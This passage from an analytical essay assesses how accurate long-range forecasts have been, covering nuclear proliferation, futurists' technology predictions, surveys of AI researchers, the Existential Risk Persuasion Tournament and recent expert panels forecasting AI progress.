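Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of this growth occurred because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which leaves more to get wrong. The imaginary forecaster's score gets worse for the same reason, so the share of its error that the real forecasters avoided is a better measure of skill. On borders, they avoided about a third of it at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists avoided about two thirds at 10 years and half at 25.

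Long-range forecasts also require some arithmetic. If the chance of an event in one period is $f$ and stays constant, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A 10% chance in five years therefore becomes a 41% chance in 25 years. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists' estimates were closest to the formula. Someone can judge the present risk well and still give a 25-year forecast that is much too low.

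This study shows that forecasting skill is possible 25 years ahead, which some sceptics had denied. But all the nuclear successes come from three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The significance tests also treat one country at 5, 10 and 25 years as three separate questions, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A sceptic could add that the specialists merely knew to rule out countries such as Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists still did better when only hard cases were counted, such as the three countries that declared plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. They concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

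The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists put it at 11%, and the others at 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. A single use would have reversed that ranking, and no one could have predicted the reversal from the specialists' good record on which countries would build bombs.

### Forecasts of new technology

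Transformative AI is a technology, so past technology forecasts may be a closer comparison than forecasts about borders or bombs. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each had come true on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the predictions were judged at least half true. The share counted as correct rises to 89% if a prediction only had to point to a line of research that had made progress and was still active.

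The 89% means little, because armies pay for much of this research, and a prediction could pass partly because armies had believed it and kept funding the work. Even the 76% comes from a fairly easy test. A prediction passed if a single working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, whether as a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental deployment. The test also did not count technologies the forecasters failed to foresee, so someone who correctly predicted ten modest inventions but missed the one that changed warfare would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation.

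Fye and colleagues found a much lower success rate in 2013. Kott and Perconti report that only 14% of the technology forecasts in that study that looked more than about ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of shorter-range ones. But Fye and colleagues required the technology to arrive close to the predicted date, using the 30% rule that Mullins later borrowed. A forecast of a technology that arrived 15 years early would pass Kott and Perconti's test but fail this one. The two results are compatible if forecasters are fairly good at predicting what will be invented but bad at predicting when. AI timelines are mostly about when, so the lower figure is more relevant, although Muehlhauser's criticisms of Mullins's method also apply to it.

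Some technologies were easier to predict than others. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for sensors, communications and other information technology, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Richard Albright had earlier found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

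### The dispute over the futurists

The forecasts Albright studied came from *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 technologies they considered very likely by that year. A panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the predictions accurate. They counted widespread business use of computers as a success and human hibernation for months at a time as a failure.

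Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded from the 45% result that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" technologies and gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 were even more likely. Someone who gave each of the 100 a 90% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

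Holden Karnofsky was more forgiving in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), arguing that people can make interesting predictions that are often right and still be far too sure of them. He wanted to test thinkers who had not become famous for being right, so he asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to grade the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their nonfiction, and Karnofsky counted predictions at least 30 years ahead.

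The writers' apparent accuracy depends on which predictions one counts. Unless otherwise stated, these percentages exclude predictions that the graders considered ambiguous or near misses.

| Share correct | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Technology only | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Technology only, ambiguous ones counted as wrong | 48% | 43% | 35% |
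| Difficult predictions only | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Asimov scores 83% on the strictest selection, which includes only difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, but that is just five out of six. The difficulty ratings are guesses about what would have seemed obvious decades ago. Most of the predictions in the full set had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average time span.

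Individual grades are also debatable. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, apparently taking him to mean travel for the masses, although the first person went to space in 1961. A reader objected to the grade in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so quoting only one of these predictions could make him look right or wrong.

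The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his own predictions, but outside graders scored them much lower. According to Karnofsky, they found that his 1999 predictions about 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost 3 to 1. Even these comparisons are lenient, because they give full credit to "weakly true" predictions. Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine", but a reader who relied on the 2019 predictions as written would have been badly misled.

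Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good forecasting record. He expects today's forecasts of transformative AI to be better than these earlier ones, because people have spent thousands of hours on them and trained themselves in calibration. The training may well reduce overconfidence, but it is less clear that the hours will help. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work at a research institute and scored 45%, almost the same as Asimov's 44% for casual predictions. The questions were different, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that effort makes long-range forecasts more accurate.

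He also argues that even a hit rate like Asimov's would be enough to take transformative AI seriously. That is reasonable if the alternative is to ignore it. But a writer's average hit rate is not the probability that a particular prediction will come true. Heinlein's 32% hit rate includes safe predictions, such as nobody inventing time travel, and only one of his 17 difficult predictions came true.

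### What carries over to AI

The nuclear specialists' forecasts are the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but the specialists had two advantages that AI forecasters lack. First, countries rarely change their nuclear status, so a forecaster who knew the situation in 1997 still knew most of what mattered in 2010, whereas AI can change a great deal in a year. Second, the specialists could draw on decades of experience with countries that had built bombs, tried to, or given up.

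The border forecasts may be a better guide to AI, since the specialists who made them lacked well-tested principles. At 25 years, their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the base rate. Computing costs are a partial exception, because they have followed long, steady trends like those that made the 1967 computer forecasts accurate. But a forecaster who correctly predicts the cost of computing in 2045 still has to judge what AI will be able to do with it.

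## How well did AI researchers predict their own field?

AI researchers seem well placed to judge what AI will do with cheaper computing, and they have published predictions since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range of dates or, where the prediction gave probabilities, the year with a 50% chance.

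Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could not score predictions whose dates had not yet passed. Instead, they looked at how many years ahead people had predicted it would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest.

Armstrong and Sotala's other finding, that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that described how each person reached their prediction, and treated the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" as the experts' predictions. They agreed this was an error. People still cite the result, but it does not show that experts predict no better than anyone else.

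The resemblance to failed predictions does not depend on that column, but it is only a weak reason for caution. If people say in every decade that AI is 20 years away, and it eventually arrives, the last group to say so will be right.

### The surveys led by Katja Grace

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them, and who may be unusually excited or sceptical. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues instead wrote to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers in 2016, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the topic, and those who replied were similar to those who did not in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin.

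Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with mostly the same questions. Some respondents said when they expected HLMI, and others said when they expected full automation of labour. Full automation of labour means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which the combined answers in the first three surveys reached a 50% chance of each.

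| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are not the answers of a typical respondent. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, showing the probability that the event happens by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $N$ people and found the year $t_{50}$ when the average reached 50%:

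$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t_{50}) = 0.5$$

An average like this can hide large disagreements. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers, giving equal weight to the question about automating all tasks and the one about automating all occupations. In the combined results, the median expert put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts said 1% or less and another quarter said 60% or more.

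### Why two similar questions gave such different dates

A consistent person would expect full automation no later than HLMI. Every job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. But in 2023 the combined forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. Although different people answered the two questions, Grace assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, offers no firm explanation. It suggests that if both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning people's answers depended on the wording.

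The order of the questions may have contributed. People estimated when AI could do particular jobs, such as surgery and truck driving, before they reached the question about full automation, so they had just been thinking about what makes jobs difficult. The 2016 answers about one of these jobs, AI research, also conflict with the answers about HLMI. HLMI would have to be able to do AI research, so AI research cannot take longer to automate than HLMI takes to arrive. Yet respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI research 109 years away. For those from North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years.

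Naming a job may make people think of everything a machine would have to get right, while "machine intelligence" may make them think of recent progress. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the 2023 instructions were to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Nobody has established how much either explanation contributes.

Smaller changes in wording also changed the forecasts. Some people were asked for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its probability by a fixed year. Both questions measure the same belief, but in the 2016 survey, people asked for a year gave one image-recognition task a 50% chance by 2020, while people asked for a probability gave it a 50% chance by 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022)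 found the same effect in a separate survey, mostly from 2019, of 296 researchers. People who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities.

Scott Alexander's review of the surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared these effects to a 2010 opinion poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". People with firm views would have answered both questions the same way, but people without them formed an opinion as they read, and the wording influenced it. Many of the AI researchers had spent their careers on narrower problems, such as computer vision, and may never have thought carefully about when machines would outperform people at everything. The 69-year gap suggests that many were reporting an intuition they had just formed.

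### The 13-year shift

The date researchers predicted for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. Grace also recruited from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two, so some of the change could reflect who answered. But the predicted date for full automation also moved earlier, and both changes are consistent with language models having surprised researchers.

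The 2023 date is better informed than the 2022 one, but the shift also shows how unreliable the earlier date was. One year of new products moved the date by 13 years, so either the products were very strong evidence or the researchers had not thought much about where language models were heading. Their other answers suggest the second, since in 2022 they expected it would take years for AI to do several things that ChatGPT could do within months.

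The predicted date for full automation is even less stable. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period of rapid progress in AI, and then moved 48 years earlier. About three years after the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of its respondents about HLMI again. The group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people who had already considered the question had settled on an answer.

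### The milestones that came due

Grace also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The predicted dates for many of these have passed, so they provide something like the track record that HLMI forecasts lack.

In June 2023 Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts with what had happened, using the median year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of reaching each milestone. By his count, the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had also given years by which they were 90% confident of success, and AI had missed only one of those deadlines, for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander judged their forecast that AI would write good history essays in 2023 to be exactly right. He found it hard to call the 2016 survey anything other than "just right".

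That verdict depends on several debatable choices. By the dates in Alexander's table, six milestones came early, but eight came late or were overdue. He lists two of the early ones, transcribing speech as well as a human and turning a video into a 3D model, as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey but as not achieved when he grades the 2022 survey. If those two don't count, only four came early, and the researchers look too optimistic. The essay forecast is also less exact than it seems, because the combined estimate that Grace and colleagues published, which included the answers given as probabilities, was 2026 rather than 2023.

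The newsletter Planned Obsolescence pointed out a pattern in researchers' errors: AI had improved more slowly than they expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming. In Alexander's table, laundry folding and several video games were overdue, while writing simple programs and answering open-ended questions had come years early. The two kinds of error roughly cancelled out, so even an equal number of early and late milestones would not show that researchers understood where AI was going.

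Some of the largest errors also could not yet be seen in 2023. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and Alexander could only list that milestone as pending. AI has since reached it, about 40 years early, so a grader in 2026 would judge the same forecasts much more harshly.

### Why the 2022 forecasts looked worse

Grace asked about the same milestones in 2022, and the earliest median date in that survey was 2024. Alexander, writing in 2023, found that nine milestones had come earlier than the respondents expected and none later. No milestone could have been late yet, so the result reflects less badly on the forecasts than it seems to.

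A fairer test uses the dates by which respondents gave each milestone only a 10% chance of being reached. If they were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would eventually be reached before those dates, but eight already had been.

Some of the eight questions were strange because AI had already reached the milestone before the survey. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents predicted this would happen in 2027. They may have assumed that Grace would not ask about something that had already happened, so they must have misunderstood the question. Alexander therefore looked at five milestones that AI reached only with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey ended. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, about as long as they predicted for other hard problems.

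The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when Alexander wrote.

Alexander suspects that researchers from the same conferences seemed so accurate in 2016 and so inaccurate in 2022 because they were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that people always say transformative AI is about 30 years away. Similarly, someone who always says a moderately hard problem will take six years would predict 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first prediction is off by one year and the second by five.

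The dates support his suspicion. In 2016, the median answer for 15 of the 32 milestones was exactly ten years away. In 2022, it was exactly five years away for 16 of them and exactly ten for another six. People who had estimated each task carefully would be unlikely to agree so often on round numbers. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years away. So some of the 2016 respondents' apparent accuracy may have come from the chance of which year Grace surveyed them.

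### The Millennium Prize forecast

More than 1,000 researchers answered Grace's survey in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports their median estimate that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each one. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

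Twenty-one months later, AI solved another. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that verifies each logical step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in November.

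An event that comes 28 years before a median date is a bad miss, but a median alone does not show how surprised the researchers should be. Suppose someone expected a 50% chance by 2054 and thought the chance was the same every year. By the formula for repeated periods, they would have given about a 4% chance to a solution within 21 months:

$$1 - 0.5^{\,1.75/29.5} \approx 0.04$$

Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance sometimes happen, so this outcome alone would not prove the researchers incompetent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds less evidence than an independent event would, because similar advances in AI led to both proofs. But the miss was in the same direction as the earlier ones on theorems, programming and written answers, and bad luck is an unconvincing explanation for all of them together.

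Todd, who writes about AI timelines and expected faster progress than most people did, also got this wrong, putting the chance at 7% by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which AI was already learning to do, and having new ideas. Many people share that intuition, and it was reasonable before anyone had tested it, but AI crossed the gap quickly in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to expect this. When he predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

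### What does a survey median measure?

Grace and colleagues gave two reasons in 2017 to expect useful forecasts from AI researchers. First, although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, and experts might be able to extrapolate similar trends in AI. Second, combining many people's forecasts can be much more accurate than relying on one person chosen at random.

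Combining forecasts helps most when people make different mistakes. If half of them are ten years too early and half are ten years too late, the errors cancel. But if nearly everyone underestimates language models, or gives a later date because the question mentions jobs, surveying a thousand more people makes the average more precise without removing the shared error. The surveys show both of these shared errors, along with differences that are hard to attribute to knowledge of AI. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America, while seniority and citation count made no clear difference.

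A survey median is therefore a good measure of what AI researchers say and how their opinions change, but a much weaker measure of when HLMI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues find it more informative that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. That agreement is some evidence, but it would be stronger if the methods were independent. The people who answer surveys and trade in markets read about the same new AI systems, so one impressive release can move their forecasts at the same time.

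Alexander still thinks the forecasts are worth having. He argues that people who just say "we don't know" tend to slip from "it isn't definitely soon" to "it must be late", or the reverse. He also warns against adjusting the experts' dates for a supposed bias, because each side in the debate sees bias only in the other, and the experts have already tried to correct for their own.

His warning was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. On a question with a clear outcome, researchers have since underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades. Someone forecasting AI's progress in mathematics or programming today would be right to expect more than the surveys suggest.

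The date for HLMI is harder to correct, because HLMI arrives only when machines have mastered every task. Researchers were much too pessimistic about proving theorems, but in 2016 they were too optimistic about folding laundry, and a physical task like that could be among the last to be mastered. If so, HLMI could come later than the surveyed researchers predicted, despite AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But AI that can do original research might help engineers build better robots, and then its early success in mathematics would bring the last tasks forward too. We can't tell which of these effects is larger from the milestones whose predicted dates have passed.

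## How well did practised forecasters predict recent AI progress?

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, though mainly about politics and economics. In 2022 a large group of them made predictions about AI alongside specialists, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare the two groups.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The earlier estimates of extinction from AI came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Williams, who helped the institute write up the answers on pandemics, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's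 version looks right, since 89 superforecasters filled in a survey before the tournament began.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged teams argued about the questions again, and everyone submitted a final individual forecast. Each team also wrote down the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, and on questions about the distant future they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

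The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% |

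In the rows for a single cause, the experts are specialists in that subject, and for pathogens there were only seven of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios were almost the same. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how dangerous the world is in general, and knowing more about AI would not have resolved it.

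The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Some participants later said the format made it hard to change anyone's mind. They argued in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies.

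In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, warned that researchers don't know how to elicit very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Superforecasters are probably less affected by the format because they are more used to probabilities, but nobody has measured how much less.

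Superforecasters were not always consistent either. After the tournament, 78 of them gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The same people gave 3% for 2100, even though an event cannot become less likely when it has 30 more years to happen.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results. Three are scores on tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (the 57-subject exam) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

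| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much less than AI achieved, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios together would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But they weren't independent, because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them. If they were really one event, the evidence would favour the experts only as much as the Olympiad result does alone, by a little under 4 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between, so the results favour the experts on AI, but by much less than 65 to 1.

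An earlier contest had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of how AI would score on tests including MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. In the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

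Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. So forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about the technologies they study.

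Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Practised forecasters clearly have some skill, since both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Even so, the typical individual did no better than two rules that need no judgement: predict that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. These rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

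### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. Every correlation between accuracy and long-term risk estimates was close to zero, so the forecasters' accuracy gave little reason to trust the low estimates of extinction risk from AI over the high ones.

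Neither sceptics nor people who fear AI can therefore cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters tended to share their view. The result also weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% because of who gave it, at least for forecasters as skilled as these.

The result does not show that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions, and it could have missed a real connection. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before it is statistically significant. Suppose that the true correlation between lasting skill and beliefs about extinction is 0.3, but that only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on these questions reflects lasting skill, and the rest is luck. The correlation one should then expect to see is

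$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.15$$

so a study of this size would miss the connection about half the time. The questions were also a poor test of the disagreement about AI, since most had nothing to do with it. Accuracy on bioweapons and carbon capture may say little about who understands AI.

There was another reason to expect no correlation. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. If worried and unworried people give similar answers about 2024, that year's outcomes cannot show who is right about 2100.

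Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. That could explain the pattern of ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, but so could a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable.

More results will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, although only five AI experts answered.

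### Forecasts for 2025

Participants in the tournament forecast AI progress about three years ahead, and they made all their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, is a fairer test of what forecasters can do now. In it, 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, compared the answers with what happened. The table shows the five AI tests that the survey covered. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, a score of 1 matches a baseline that human experts set.

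| Test | Score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These were good forecasts of very large changes, except on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the reasoning that a few dozen people had given. Some had judged how hard the problems looked instead of extending the trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at these tasks might also be good at hacking.

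The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%, while people were still submitting forecasts. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five tests, about 81% of the ranges did, which is almost perfect calibration. But only about a third of the participants gave ranges, and all the ranges for one test were checked against the same result, so this is much less evidence than hundreds of independent forecasts would provide.

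They did worse on the effects of AI. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was \$16 billion, but the true figure was \$30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the true figure. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of \$4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about \$6.4 billion would have given only \$19.2 billion.

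By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did.

Most of the 421 participants were not superforecasters. They had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their success on the tests shows that people can forecast AI progress a year ahead without consistently underestimating it. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results do not show that people who expect HLMI soon are better forecasters. This is similar to the null result from the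 2022 tournament.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a more systematic effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The time-horizon and AGI forecasts described earlier came from its survey of April and May 2026. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month, and will continue until 2028. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute will eventually know which of them were right and what those people believe about other questions.

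The panel's first forecasts soon proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The error was smaller than the five years these percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen. Earlier models had solved one each, but different ones, so together they had already solved three.

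FrontierMath is a more convincing example. In the panel's first surveys, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would master the test by the end of 2030. In his October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts, Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% in September. As a member of the panel, he had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other members predicted.

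Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that only the leaders of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic. He thinks even they were only slightly off. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. In an estimate added to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 75% of the speed the scenario described.

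Todd's judgement of the company leaders is the least certain part of his review, because their statements are hard to score and the deadlines for some of the boldest have not passed. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction has another year to come true. In May 2025 he said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading this did not happen, and the error was more than slight.

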